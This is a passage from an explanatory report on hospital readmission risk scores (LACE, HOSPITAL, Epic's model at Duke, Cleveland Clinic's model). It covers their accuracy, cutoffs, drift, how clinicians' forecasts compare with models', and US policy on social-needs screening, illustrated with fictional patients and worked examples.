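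El Morr and colleagues attribute the lower AUC to the patients' age, since nearly half were 80 or over and earlier studies had found that LACE works less well in older people. Another possible cause is inaccurate data entry. Nurses recorded only 4% of these admissions as acute, which seems too low for medical wards with so many very old patients. If most of the patients were in fact admitted as emergencies, most were missing 3 points from their scores. Staff also told the researchers that nurses often looked up the other items in a hurry. When a study validates a score in daily use, the AUC depends on both the formula and the data entry, and their effects can't be separated from the AUC alone.

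The HOSPITAL score, whose name is also a list of its items, has a similar difficulty. The simplified version works as follows:

- 1 point each for haemoglobin below 12 g/dl, sodium below 135 mmol/l and an unplanned admission
- 2 points for active cancer
- 2 points for two to five admissions in the past year, or 5 points for more than five
- 2 points for a long stay, which means at least five days in the United States and eight in Switzerland

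The original version of the HOSPITAL score also counts procedures, but both versions use the last blood results before discharge. Mathys, Bütikofer and colleagues (2023), in *The Early HOSPITAL Score to Predict 30-Day Readmission Soon After Hospitalization*, tested blood results from admission instead, in 934 medical patients at four Swiss hospitals. The AUC was 0.66 with either set of results. Early and late calculations gave the same answer for most patients, even though length of stay was still unknown at the start. Only 15% moved from low to high risk because they stayed eight days or more.

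The Swiss researchers' cutoff was only moderately useful. They call patients with 4 points or more "likely" to be readmitted, and about a third of the sample fell into that group. Only 23% of the group were readmitted or died within 30 days, and the cutoff identified 58% of all the patients who did. Mr Boyd would get 1 point for an unplanned admission and 2 for his four earlier ones. With normal blood results, his total of 3 would fall just short of the cutoff, although Duke's cutoffs would put his Epic score of 38 well into the red range.

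HOSPITAL has done better elsewhere, with an AUC of 0.72 in a study of more than 117,000 patients in four countries, cited in *Effectiveness of Transition Care Intervention Targeted to High-Risk Patients to Reduce Readmissions*. But as *The HOSPITAL score and LACE index as predictors of 30 day readmission* points out, the score's developers set out to predict potentially avoidable readmissions, whereas Medicare penalties and many later studies count unplanned readmissions, avoidable or not. AUCs for the same score may therefore measure how well it predicts different outcomes.

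### Epic's model at Duke

Duke's earlier readmission tool produced its result only after the patient had left, and the hospitals wanted a score during the stay. They considered an in-house machine-learning model and outside vendors, then chose the score that came with their Epic record system. The score went live in November 2017.

Epic built the model from the records of four hospitals with a method called LASSO, a form of penalised regression. Ordinary regression gives every variable the weight that best fits the past data, so it also picks up accidental patterns. LASSO chooses the weights that minimise

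prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A variable has to improve the predictions enough to pay for its weight, and the weights of weak variables shrink to zero. What remains is a weighted sum much like LACE, only longer and with finer weights. Staff do not enter anything, because the system recalculates the score from the record every four hours.

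Epic does not allow its customers to publish the score's variables or their weights. Gallagher and colleagues criticize one variable, which records whether anyone has ever ordered an electrocardiogram for the patient. Nearly every Duke inpatient has had one ordered, so staff there probably learn very little from it. A case manager who wants to know why Mr Boyd's score is red can see the general kinds of data involved, but an outside researcher cannot check the calculation.

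The evaluation covered 112,409 adult discharges in 2018 and 2019. Duke's overall AUCs of 0.716 to 0.760 compare well with Epic's figures of 0.69 to 0.74, so the model apparently kept its accuracy at new hospitals. The paper's two results tables assign the AUC of 0.76 to different community hospitals. The text also gives the lowest positive predictive value as 0.0217, but the 0.217 in the abstract and the table is clearly right, because 0.0217 would mean that red patients were readmitted far less often than average.

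A more important problem is that the researchers used each patient's highest score, and a patient who stays four days gets about 24 scores. A patient might score 12 on admission, when the case manager decides whom to see, and 24 on the last afternoon after a bad blood result. The study counts this patient as flagged, although the score was green when the decision was made. Using the maximum can raise sensitivity at a given cutoff but cannot lower it, because every patient who was red at the time of the decision also has a red maximum. Duke's published sensitivity of 51% to 57% is therefore an upper limit on the sensitivity of the colour staff saw at any one moment.

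Accuracy also varied by department. In oncology the AUC was 0.611 at the university hospital and 0.513, close to chance, at Duke Raleigh, where patients rated red returned at the same 20% rate as oncology patients overall. The oncology groups were probably small, since the study excluded non-surgical cancer admissions. In Gallagher and colleagues' table, surgery has the higher AUC at both hospitals that reported oncology separately, although they write that the model performed well in oncology and less well in surgery.

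### How a score becomes a tier

Duke made the top 25% of scores its high tier because staff thought they could help that many patients. If a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and 11% return, there are 110 readmissions. The hospital flags the 250 patients with the highest scores, and with a positive predictive value of 23%, about 58 of them return. The other 52 readmissions come from patients outside the high tier. In the table below, the split of those 52 between the medium and low tiers roughly follows Duke's results.

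| Tier | Patients | Readmitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (red) | 250 | 58 | 23% |
| Medium (yellow) | 250 | 28 | 11% |
| Low (green) | 500 | 24 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

Duke's table is consistent with this. At the three hospitals, the high tier included 53.4%, 50.7% and 56.7% of readmissions, which leaves between 43% and 49% outside it. Yellow patients were readmitted at about the average rate for their hospital, so a yellow rating adds little information about their risk. A green rating is more informative, because green patients were readmitted at about half the average rate or less. But half of all patients are green, so they still accounted for roughly one in five readmissions.

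A case manager who works only from the red list will therefore miss nearly half of the patients who return. In the same table, 192 of the 250 patients on the red list do not return, and some of them would have managed without any help.

The score flagged 25% of patients overall, but the share varied widely between departments. Epic's software allowed only one set of cutoffs for all three hospitals and every service. At the university hospital, 17% of general medicine patients were readmitted. The score flagged 63.1% of them and 34.5% of the others, which is about 39% of all general medicine patients (0.17 × 63.1% + 0.83 × 34.5%). The same calculation gives 37% and 39% for general medicine at the community hospitals, and 15% for surgery at the university hospital. Duke set the cutoff so that staff could keep up across all discharges, but the general medicine teams, which arranged the extra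 services, had far more than a quarter of their patients flagged red. They would have had to choose among those patients by some other means.

*Implementation Experience with a 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk Score* (Misra-Hebert, Felix and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Cleveland Clinic hospital group built its own model from 2015 records, starting with more than 200 candidate variables and keeping 18. The group set the cutoff at 40 out of 100 to flag only the 5% of patients at highest risk, partly because its follow-up programmes could handle that number. In 2016 records, this cutoff had a sensitivity of 16% and a positive predictive value of 52%.

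Those figures imply that about 17% of the patients in the test returned, a higher rate than Duke's. For 1,000 discharges, the two policies compare roughly as follows:

| | Example based on Duke | Cleveland Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| All readmissions | 110 | 170 |
| Patients flagged | 250 | 52 |
| Flagged and readmitted | 58 | 27 |
| Flagged, not readmitted | 192 | 25 |
| Readmitted, not flagged | 52 | 143 |

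The hospitals have different patients and different models, so the table cannot show which model is better, but it does show how much the cutoff matters. About half of the patients with a red banner at Cleveland Clinic are readmitted, which might justify an expensive service such as a series of home visits. But five out of six readmissions happen to patients without a banner. Duke's wider tier suits a cheap service, such as a phone call, that does little harm if the patient does not need it.

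Neither hospital based its cutoff on predicted benefit. A capacity-based threshold reflects staffing limits and keeps the list from growing so long that staff ignore it, but it still assumes that the available help should go to the patients at highest risk.

Doctors and nurse coordinators at Cleveland Clinic can refer patients to its programmes whatever their score. Misra-Hebert and colleagues regard this as some protection against the model's errors, including differences in accuracy by race. The model's sensitivity is only 16%, so referrals would have to identify many of the patients it misses.

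Its score also depends on a decision that discharge planners make. One of the 18 variables is the patient's destination, such as home, home with visiting nurses or a nursing facility, so changing the destination can change the predicted risk. It would be a mistake to try out destinations in the record and pick the one with the lowest score, because the variable's weight reflects which kinds of patients went to each destination in 2015. It does not estimate how the same patient would do in different places. Misra-Hebert and colleagues list discharge to home among the "potentially modifiable" variables. Planners can change the destination, but the study does not show that doing so would prevent readmissions.

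### Whether machine learning has helped

LACE and Epic's model both add up weighted items. Machine-learning methods such as random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks can also learn how items interact, for instance that a low sodium level matters more in a patient with heart failure. This usually makes them slightly more accurate, at least on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

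Sharda, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions Among General Internal Medicine Patients*, reviewed nine American studies published between 2014 and 2023. The largest comparison, which used a national database with more than 800,000 admissions, tested a neural network against a regression model. The network's AUC was higher for heart attacks (0.72 versus 0.68), heart failure (0.64 versus 0.60) and pneumonia (0.68 versus 0.63). Chance is an unlikely explanation because the samples were so large. A gain of 0.04 means that, out of 100 pairs of one patient who was readmitted and one who was not, the network gives the readmitted patient the higher risk score in about four more pairs than the regression model does.

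The reviewers' table includes a study that gives reason for caution about their conclusion that neural networks and random forests are "particularly effective". In that study, five models for heart attack patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had AUCs of about 0.69 to 0.70. When the researchers tested the models on 4,024 patients from Dartmouth-Hitchcock in New Hampshire, the AUCs of the two tree-based machine-learning models fell to about 0.61, while those of the three penalised regressions ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Moving to another hospital reduced accuracy far more than the choice of method had improved it, and the best model at the second hospital was one of the regressions.

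A neural network for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease appeared to perform better on new patients than on the patients it was trained on, with an AUC of 0.68 in the training sample and 0.77 in the validation sample. This is rare, and the validation sample had only 172 patients, so chance probably explains much of the difference.

Older, simpler scores can also lose accuracy at a new hospital. *External validation of the PAR-Risk Score to assess potentially avoidable hospital readmission risk* reports an AUC of 0.605 for a 12-item score in 5,985 patients at a Swiss teaching hospital. Hospitals differ in how they code diagnoses, how long they keep patients and how readily they readmit them, and any type of model can reflect patterns that come from one hospital's practices rather than from patients' illnesses.

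More recent work reports similar figures. In the preprint *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, Adisa (2026) used data from 415,231 admissions to one Boston hospital. Gradient boosting reached an AUC of 0.696 and logistic regression 0.675. The most important variable by a wide margin was the number of admissions in the previous 12 months, which is also part of the HOSPITAL score and which a nurse can read off the record. Adisa says that the new model matches or outperforms LACE, but takes the LACE figures (0.60 to 0.68) from earlier publications instead of running LACE on the Boston patients. The comparison may therefore reflect differences between the patients as much as differences between the models. The models also had no laboratory results, which might have improved them.

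Language models can read the free-text notes that other methods ignore, which ought to help with patients like Mrs Alder, whose stairs are mentioned only there. The evidence so far is disappointing. In one study in the 2025 review, rule-based software extracted seven social risk factors from the notes of heart attack patients, but adding them did not improve the predictions. A modern language model might extract more.

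*Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (Hou, Fang and Wang, 2026), also a preprint, tested how well language models predict readmission within 15 days. About half the patients in each of its two test sets had been readmitted, far more than on a real ward, so always predicting the more common outcome would be right 53.5% of the time in one set and 54.8% in the other. Claude 3.5, a general-purpose model, was right 54.1% and 57.1% of the time when given a few examples. Systems that combined several open models did no better. A smaller language model that other researchers had trained for the task was right 73.9% of the time, compared with about 65% for the best conventional neural network tested.

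The specially trained model produced the most promising result here, but its training and test patients came from the same collections of records. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. Hou and colleagues doubt that the choice of model is the main obstacle. They argue that records written before discharge contain little about what happens afterwards, and the same systems could predict deaths in hospital to some extent. Notes from the first day would not show, for example, that a patient's daughter stopped visiting in the second week.

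Neither preprint tested its model at an outside hospital. The results from outside hospitals described here give no reason to think that a more complicated method alone would make a readmission score much more accurate at another hospital.

### Drift

A model can also become less accurate over time at the same hospital. Its weights are based on past patients, but the hospital's treatments, coding and mix of patients later change. Researchers call this loss of accuracy drift.

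Duke checked the score's performance every quarter. Over two years, the AUC varied by less than 7%, and the cutoffs of 14 and 21 continued to divide patients in roughly the intended proportions. If doctors began to record more diagnoses per patient, more patients could score above these fixed cutoffs, and the red list could become too long for the staff to handle even if the score still ranked patients as well as before.

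At Cleveland Clinic, the AUC was 0.723 in the 2016 test and 0.6875 across 600,872 discharges between April 2017 and September 2020. The drop more likely happened at launch than through later drift, because the yearly results after the launch were steady. Programmers had slightly changed the validated model so that it would run inside the record system. They limited some items to one year of history, used whatever fields were available, and filled in missing values with the average patient's.

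No patient in the 2015 records had COVID-19, so the pandemic was a harder test of the score. For the 2,123 discharges with COVID-19, the AUC was 0.639, lower than the overall figure but similar to the result for other infections. In Cleveland Clinic's *Model Reliably Predicts Risk of Hospital Readmissions* (2022), Misra-Hebert says that hospitals must keep re-evaluating such models and adjust them as patients and hospitals change.

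Cleveland Clinic, like Duke, counted only returns to its own hospitals. If a competitor opened an emergency department nearby, some patients would go there instead, and the score would seem to overpredict readmissions even though patients were returning to hospital as often as before.

### When help makes a correct warning look wrong

Regular monitoring has a further problem once staff act on a score. Suppose that, without extra help, 75 of the 250 high-tier patients in the earlier example and 52 of the other 750 would be readmitted. The hospital gives all 250 a pharmacist's review and a follow-up call, which prevents 17 readmissions.

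| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| High-tier patients readmitted | 75 of 250 | 58 of 250 |
| Other patients readmitted | 52 of 750 | 52 of 750 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 59% | 53% |

The score has ranked the same patients in the same order, and the hospital has done what it hoped to do, but both accuracy measures have fallen. These measures fall further when the services work better, so a working group that saw only the right-hand column might mistakenly conclude that the model had drifted.

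Cleveland Clinic's results are consistent with this explanation. Its score was well calibrated for low-risk patients but predicted too many readmissions among patients with high scores, who were also the most likely to be offered extra help. Misra-Hebert and colleagues did not test whether the help caused the overprediction. The changes at launch could also have caused it, as could returns to other hospitals, if frequent patients were more likely to use several.

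Duke's figures show little sign of the distortion. The researchers report a calibration slope for each hospital, which is 1 when observed risks rise in step with predicted ones and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. If help had greatly reduced readmissions among red patients, the slope should have dropped below 1, but it was between 0.97 and 1.07. The services may have prevented few readmissions. Alternatively, the predictions may already reflect the effect of some help, since the four hospitals where Epic built the model presumably also gave extra help to patients who looked ill. Calibration data cannot show which explanation is correct.

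Retraining the model on recent records, the usual remedy for drift, can make its predictions worse. Suppose Mr Boyd's weekly call is what keeps him out of hospital. His record then shows a man with heart failure and four recent admissions who did not return. A model trained on many such records, without data on who received the calls, will give similar patients lower scores, and a hospital that assigns the calls by score may stop phoning them.

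## Comparisons of clinicians' forecasts with a model's

Validation studies compare a score with chance. Hospitals also need to know how it compares with their own staff, because a score that ranks patients no better than the ward team may add little. To find out, researchers ask doctors or nurses, around the day of discharge, how likely each patient is to be readmitted within 30 days, and collect the model's predictions for the same patients. They then record which patients are readmitted and calculate an AUC for each set of predictions.

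Staff and the model therefore predict the same outcome for the same patients, which makes their AUCs easier to compare than figures from separate studies. The comparison is still not quite even, because a correct warning counts as an error if the patient then gets help that prevents the outcome. This counts against doctors more than the model, since doctors can arrange early clinic visits for the patients they are worried about.

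### Staff and LACE in Los Angeles

In *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions* (2018), Miller, Nguyen and colleagues compared staff forecasts with LACE, the four-item index from Ontario, on the general medicine service of a teaching hospital in Los Angeles. Over 50 days in 2015, a medical student asked attendings (the senior doctors in charge), residents (doctors in training) and nurses to estimate each patient's percentage chance of readmission. Of the 359 patients in the analysis, 78 (22%) were readmitted. The average forecasts in the table are calculated from the published averages for patients who were and were not readmitted.

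| Forecaster | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendings | 0.689 | 0.603 to 0.776 | 35% |
| Residents | 0.641 | 0.543 to 0.739 | 37% |
| Nurses | 0.628 | 0.540 to 0.716 | 33% |
| LACE | 0.620 | 0.521 to 0.718 | (a score, not a percentage) |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the four could be due to chance. The paper's title says that clinicians predict readmissions "as well as" LACE, but with only 78 readmissions, attendings could also be clearly better than LACE or slightly worse.

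Staff ranked patients moderately well, but their forecasts were poorly calibrated. Attendings' forecasts averaged 48% for patients who returned and 31% for those who did not, both well above the real rate of 22%. Multiplying every attending's forecast by 0.62 would have brought the average to about the real rate without changing the AUC.

Whether inflated forecasts matter depends on how the hospital uses them. A case manager with room for ten patients only has to identify the ten at highest risk, so it does no harm if all the percentages are too high. But if the hospital offers a home visit to anyone above 30%, inflated forecasts will fill the list with patients whose real risk is much lower.

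LACE was also poorly calibrated, but it underestimated the risk. The average score was about 10, which the Ontario formula converts to a risk of about 12%, little more than half the actual rate. The usual cutoff of 10 didn't distinguish patients well either, since at least half of those who stayed out of hospital scored 10 or more. Miller and colleagues attribute the high scores to the hospital's many patients with several serious illnesses.

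They also tested whether LACE improved on forecasts that staff had already made. The improvement was statistically significant for residents but not for attendings or nurses, and they suggest that the index helps only inexperienced clinicians. The estimates give little support for that distinction, because each extra LACE point raised the odds of readmission by 10% after adjusting for residents' or nurses' forecasts and by 8% after adjusting for attendings'. The nurses' result probably fell short of significance because nearly a third of their forecasts were missing.

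### Doctors and a larger model at Parkland

Few studies compare clinicians' forecasts with a model's. Of the nine machine-learning studies that Sharda and colleagues reviewed, only one asked clinicians for their own forecasts. That study, *Man vs. Machine* (Nguyen, Washington and colleagues, 2021), comes from Parkland Hospital in Dallas, a public hospital with many poor and uninsured patients.

In September and October 2017, the researchers asked 106 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors, to rate the readmission risk of patients about to go home from 1 to 5. The clinicians did not know the model's prediction, which used 24 variables from the record, including laboratory results, vital signs and earlier admissions. The researchers checked for readmissions at 80 hospitals within 100 miles, whereas the Los Angeles team could detect only readmissions to its own institution. Of 1,183 hospital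 stays, 246 (20.8%) were followed by a readmission.

The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Doctors | Model | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 43.9% | 75.2% | 65.5% |
| Stays rated high-risk | 305 | 664 | 473 |
| Readmitted | 108 | 185 | 161 |
| Not readmitted | 197 | 479 | 312 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model was better at predicting who would return and the doctors at predicting who would not. Much of that difference comes from the cutoffs, which classed many more stays as high risk for the model than for the doctors. A doctor's rating counted as high if it was 4 or 5, which covered 26% of stays. The model's cutoff was the level of risk that marked the top two-fifths of an earlier set of patients, and 56% of stays at Parkland met it.

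The Parkland researchers also say that doctors underestimated the risk. Staff in Los Angeles overestimated it, but the two results do not necessarily conflict. A rating of 3 out of 5 does not stand for any particular percentage, so the Parkland ratings cannot be checked for calibration as the Los Angeles forecasts can.

### Why two weak forecasts can be better together

Although the doctors and the model had the same AUC, they often disagreed about individual patients. They gave the same rating, high or low, in only 56.7% of stays, not much more than chance would produce. This disagreement makes it worthwhile to combine their forecasts.

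Suppose a hospital discharges 500 patients and 100 of them return. A doctor flags 60 of the 100 who return and 120 of the 400 who don't. A model flags the same number in each group, but its mistakes are independent of the doctor's. The patients flagged by both will then include 36 who return (60% of 60) and 36 who don't (30% of 120).

| Flagged by | Patients | Readmitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
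| Doctor and model | 72 | 36 | 50% |
| Only one of them | 216 | 48 | 22% |
| Neither | 212 | 16 | 8% |

Each list alone has a positive predictive value of 33% and an AUC of 0.65. Ranking patients by their number of flags raises the AUC to 0.72. A case manager with 72 places would reach about 24 of the patients who return if she picked at random from the doctor's list, and 36 if she took the patients flagged by both doctor and model. Combining the lists would not have helped if the doctor and the model had flagged the same 180 people.

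The doctors' and the model's errors at Parkland were close to independent, at least among the patients who returned. Readmissions that the doctors caught and the model missed made up 9.3% of all readmissions, compared with the 10.9% expected if the errors were fully independent. Nguyen and colleagues combined the model's score and the doctor's rating in a regression, which had an AUC of 0.70, significantly higher than that of either forecast alone. They appear to have fitted the regression to the same patients on whom they measured it, so the gain of 0.04 might be smaller elsewhere. But the regression had only two inputs, which limited how much it could overfit.

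The doctors' contribution is less clear. Staff can see things that the record often lacks, such as whether a patient understands the new medicines, means to take them, or has a husband at home who already looks exhausted. This knowledge did not give doctors the advantage that the Parkland researchers expected. In the 296 stays for which the doctor named a social problem, mental illness or substance use as the most likely reason for a return, the model ranked patients slightly better than the doctors did. But the combined forecast had an AUC of 0.74 for these stays, so the doctors' ratings still seem to have held information that the model lacked.

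The Los Angeles results are also mixed. Patients whom attendings described as not following their treatment had 81% higher odds of readmission, but those described as having poor social support did not have clearly higher odds. Nurses' forecasts had an AUC of 0.778 for patients who, in the nurses' view, understood their illness poorly. That figure comes from 44 patients and is the highest of 24 subgroup figures, so it may well be due to chance.

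### Where staff did worse

*Predicting hospital readmission risk* (Walji, McIsaac and colleagues, 2021) compared LACE with the forecasts of 21 family doctors in Toronto, who might be expected to forecast well because they may have known a patient for years. The doctors read each hospital discharge summary and rated the patient's risk as low, medium or high. Their AUC was 0.57 and that of LACE was 0.65, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Readmission rates were 12%, 14% and 21% for patients the doctors rated low, medium and high risk, and 9%, 15% and 25% for the corresponding LACE groups.

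The family doctors lacked information about emergency visits, which LACE counts, because Ontario hospitals do not consistently tell them about these visits. Patients with a visit in the previous six months were twice as likely to be readmitted as those without (18.6% against 9.1%). The doctors had also not seen the patient in hospital. In this comparison, their long acquaintance with patients did not make up for the information they lacked.

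The study was small, with 32 readmissions in the analysis. Walji and colleagues rightly excluded 21 patients because the doctor already knew about the readmission when filling in the form, but this means that many of the earliest readmissions are missing.

An earlier American study had even more discouraging results. Nazima Allaudeen and her colleagues asked doctors, nurses and case managers to predict readmissions among patients aged 65 and over who were leaving a San Francisco teaching hospital. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, staff had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.59, and a standard risk questionnaire had 0.56. In *Think you can predict readmissions?*, an article in Today's Hospitalist, Allaudeen says there was "no statistical difference between doctors' judgment and flipping a coin".

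With about 160 patients, however, each of those AUCs is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction, so the interns' 0.59 is compatible with the Los Angeles residents' 0.641. Miller and colleagues suggest two further reasons for their better result: they included younger adults, and hospitals had focused much more on readmissions in the years between the studies.

Case managers had the lowest AUC in San Francisco, at 0.50, which is no better than chance. But as Mrs Alder's case shows, predicting who will return is a different task from judging who needs help, so this result doesn't show that hospitals are wrong to rely on case managers' judgement to correct a score.

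*Assess the Performance and Cost-Effectiveness of LACE and HOSPITAL Re-Admission Prediction Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a study from Taiwan, compares two models with simulated physician forecasts for home care patients. It estimates that preventive help would cut readmissions by 39% if patients were chosen using LACE, by 43% if they were chosen using the HOSPITAL score and by 10% if an attending physician chose them. The researchers took the physician's sensitivity (23%) and specificity (84%) from an earlier study, and assumed that help prevents half of the readmissions it is meant to prevent.

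The simulated physician also chose patients for help in only 19% of hospital stays, compared with 67% for LACE and 72% for HOSPITAL. For every 10% of stays that received help, readmissions fell by about 5.4% with the physician, 5.9% with LACE and 6.0% with HOSPITAL. Choosing patients at random would have reduced them by 5%. Nearly all of the models' apparent advantage therefore came from helping more people.

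### Comparisons with newer models

The models in these studies are several years old, but newer ones often predict readmission no better. The best readmission model in *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine*, published in 2026, had an AUC of 0.645. The paper cites reviews in which such models had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.70, whatever the algorithm.

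One language model, NYUTron, has done better. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, trained it on millions of clinical notes from NYU Langone Health in New York, then adjusted it to predict readmission from discharge notes. Its AUC was about 0.80 on notes written after the training period. Part of this result may be due to the hospital's patients, since a conventional machine-learning model using only the LACE items reached about 0.745 on the same task, well above what LACE usually achieves.

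Jiang and colleagues also gave 20 discharge summaries to six physicians. Eleven of the 20 patients had been readmitted. The median physician identified half of them, NYUTron identified nine, and both wrongly flagged one of the other nine patients. This suggests that the model can find signals in a discharge summary that doctors overlook, though 20 cases are very few. As in NYU's later test with nurse case managers, the physicians had only text. They had never met the patients, so the test left out whatever doctors learn at the bedside, which is the main reason to ask for their forecasts.

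The largest recent comparison concerns a different outcome, admission to hospital. In the study behind *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, triage nurses at six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai system recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted. According to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), the machine-learning model was right in 85.4% of 46,912 visits and the nurses in 81.6%. The model's sensitivity was 70.8% and the nurses' was 64.8%. These figures imply that the model's specificity was also higher, so it did not gain sensitivity simply by flagging more patients, as the Parkland model did.

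Adding the nurses' predictions to the Mount Sinai model did not improve it, possibly because the model also processed clinical text. If nurses write down their concerns at triage, that text already contains much of what they know, and their separate predictions add little. The same could happen with readmission models as they begin to use ward notes, at least for the concerns that staff record.

### From a forecast to an override

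None of these studies tested overrides. The Parkland figures do allow a rough calculation of what happened when doctor and model disagreed:

| Doctor's rating | Model's rating | Stays | Readmitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 230 | 85 | 37% |
| High | Low | 75 | 23 | 31% |
| Low | High | 435 | 100 | 23% |
| Low | Low | 445 | 38 | 9% |

The published percentages are not fully consistent, so the counts are approximate. The doctor alone may have rated as many as 95 stays high, which would lower that rate to 24%.

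If a hospital had used the model to choose patients and let doctors add others they were worried about, the additions would have been reasonable. Patients whom only the doctor rated high returned far more often than those whom both rated low. Letting doctors remove patients looks riskier, because those whom only the model rated high still returned slightly more often than average and accounted for 100 of the 246 readmissions.

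Doctors at Parkland also rated their confidence in each forecast. When they were confident, they and the model both had an AUC of 0.70. When they were not, their AUC was 0.59 and the model's was 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors seem to have been more confident about patients who were easier for anyone to predict. Their confidence did not identify the cases in which they predicted better than the model, as it would need to if a hospital let doctors overrule the model only when they felt sure.

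Real overrides could turn out better or worse than this calculation suggests. The Parkland doctors had not seen the model's rating, so they never had to decide that it was wrong about a particular patient. Someone who sees a red score and still disagrees may have a specific reason, or may be used to ignoring red scores. The doctors also faced no consequences for a wrong forecast, whereas adding a patient in practice takes up a case manager's time. Each set of hospital readmission forecasts came from a single hospital, and staff made them at or near discharge, when most of the planning is over and they know much more than a doctor does on the first day.

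Po, Huang and colleagues note in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (2026) that a ranking by risk also does not measure predicted benefit. When Mr Boyd's case manager took him off her list, she may have expected him to return, as the model predicted. If so, a forecasting study would record no difference between her forecast and the model's.

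## Surveys and audits of social needs and patient groups that scores miss

Ms Cole is a third fictional patient. She is 44, has no long-term illness, and comes in through the emergency department with an infected cut on her hand. After two days of antibiotics she is well enough to leave. She scores 5 points on LACE, a risk of about 5%, and 0 on the ESDP. She has been sleeping in her car since she left a violent partner, but neither score has an item for this. Hospitals ask social-needs questions to find patients like her.

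### From a question to a flag

A hospital can learn about Ms Cole's housing by asking her or by looking for signs in her record. *Social Risks and Health Care Use in Medically Complex Patients* (Tucher, Steele and colleagues, 2024) describes how Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 4.3 million members, does both. Its questionnaires, including Your Current Life Situation, cover transport, housing, food, money and isolation.

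A nurse usually asks questions about social needs at admission, though a social worker may ask them later or the patient may fill in a form alone. The answers go into fixed fields in the record, and the system flags worrying ones. If the hospital has set up a rule, the flag starts a social work consult. Otherwise, someone has to look up the answer, and the doctor discharging Ms Cole sees a green score and a patient who looks well.

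Medical coders can also assign a diagnosis code to a documented problem, such as Z59.02 for unsheltered homelessness. They normally do this after the patient has left, when they prepare the bill, so the code can inform later scores and research but not that discharge.

Hospitals lose track of some patients at each step. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 inpatients have a serious social need, and staff are as likely to question these patients as the other 800.

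| Step | Patients with a need who remain |
|---|---|
| All patients with a need | 200 |
| Staff ask the questions (70%) | 140 |
| The patient agrees to answer (90%) | 126 |
| The patient discloses the need (80%) | 101 |
| A coder adds a code (50%) | 50 |

Counting codes would put the share of patients with a need at 5%, when the true share was 20%. In practice, some patients' needs are probably missed more often than others', because staff are more likely to skip the questions when a patient arrives at night, is confused or needs an interpreter.

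An unanswered question can also be scored as a "no". According to Misra-Hebert and colleagues, Cleveland Clinic's readmission score replaces a missing categorical value with the most common one. One of its variables covers language barriers, poor health literacy and impaired cognition. The most common value is presumably "none", so a patient who was never assessed would get the same score as one without any of these difficulties.

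Using signs of social need already in the record avoids some of these losses because nobody has to ask the patient. Kaiser's researchers counted a patient as having a social risk if the patient either reported one, or lived in a neighbourhood in the more deprived half and had at least one other sign. These signs included living alone, seeing a social worker in the past year, missing seven appointments in six months, and changing address twice in a year. By these criteria, 23% of 97,252 patients with complex medical needs had a social risk.

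The signs identify only problems that show up in the data. Mrs Alder lives alone with steep stairs, which would be a problem in any neighbourhood, but she would be counted only if hers were deprived enough. Ms Cole's record may still show her old address. The study also excluded 2,168 people without a mailing address in Northern California, which may have removed some homeless patients along with those who had moved away.

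### What Medicare requires hospitals to report

Medicare briefly pressed hospitals to screen inpatients for social needs. CMS adopted two measures for its hospital quality reporting programme: the share of adult inpatients screened for problems with food, housing, transport, utilities and personal safety, and the share of screened patients who had such a problem. It has since removed both, starting with the 2024 reporting year, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* (2026). CMS's *FY 2026 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2025) dates the rule's publication to 4 August 2025, seven months after that reporting year ended.

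Hospitals can still screen inpatients for social needs, but the programme no longer requires them to report how many they screen or how many need help, so they no longer risk losing money if they skip the screening. A hospital that fails the programme's reporting requirements loses a quarter of the yearly adjustment for rising costs. For fiscal year 2027, Health Policy Alternatives puts the loss at 0.8 percentage points, which leaves a payment increase of 1.5% instead of 2.3%.

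CMS cited cost as a reason for removing the screening measures, according to the American Society of Hematology, while some commenters argued that the screenings "provide critical insights into patient needs". Both sides have a point. The measures recorded whether a hospital asked about patients' needs and what patients answered, but not whether anyone helped, so a hospital with no social workers could have reported perfect screening.

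CMS also dropped the two measures for inpatient psychiatric facilities in a rule in the Federal Register (2025). Another rule in the Federal Register removed four social-needs items from the standard patient assessment for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. This matters for patients who go on to rehabilitation, because the facility then has to plan their return home.

Some diagnosis codes count as a "complication or comorbidity", a status that can move a hospital stay into a better-paid group. AHIMA's *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026) reports that ten codes for homelessness, inadequate housing and unstable housing lost that status on 1 October 2026. RACmonitor's *CMS Proposes Removal of Homelessness as a CC*, written while the change was still a proposal, describes it as a return to paying for clinical severity rather than social complexity.

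Coders can still use the ten codes, but hospitals now have less reason to look for the problems they record. If the number of patients coded as homeless falls in 2027, the payment change will be at least as likely an explanation as a fall in homelessness.

### Whether social data improve a readmission score

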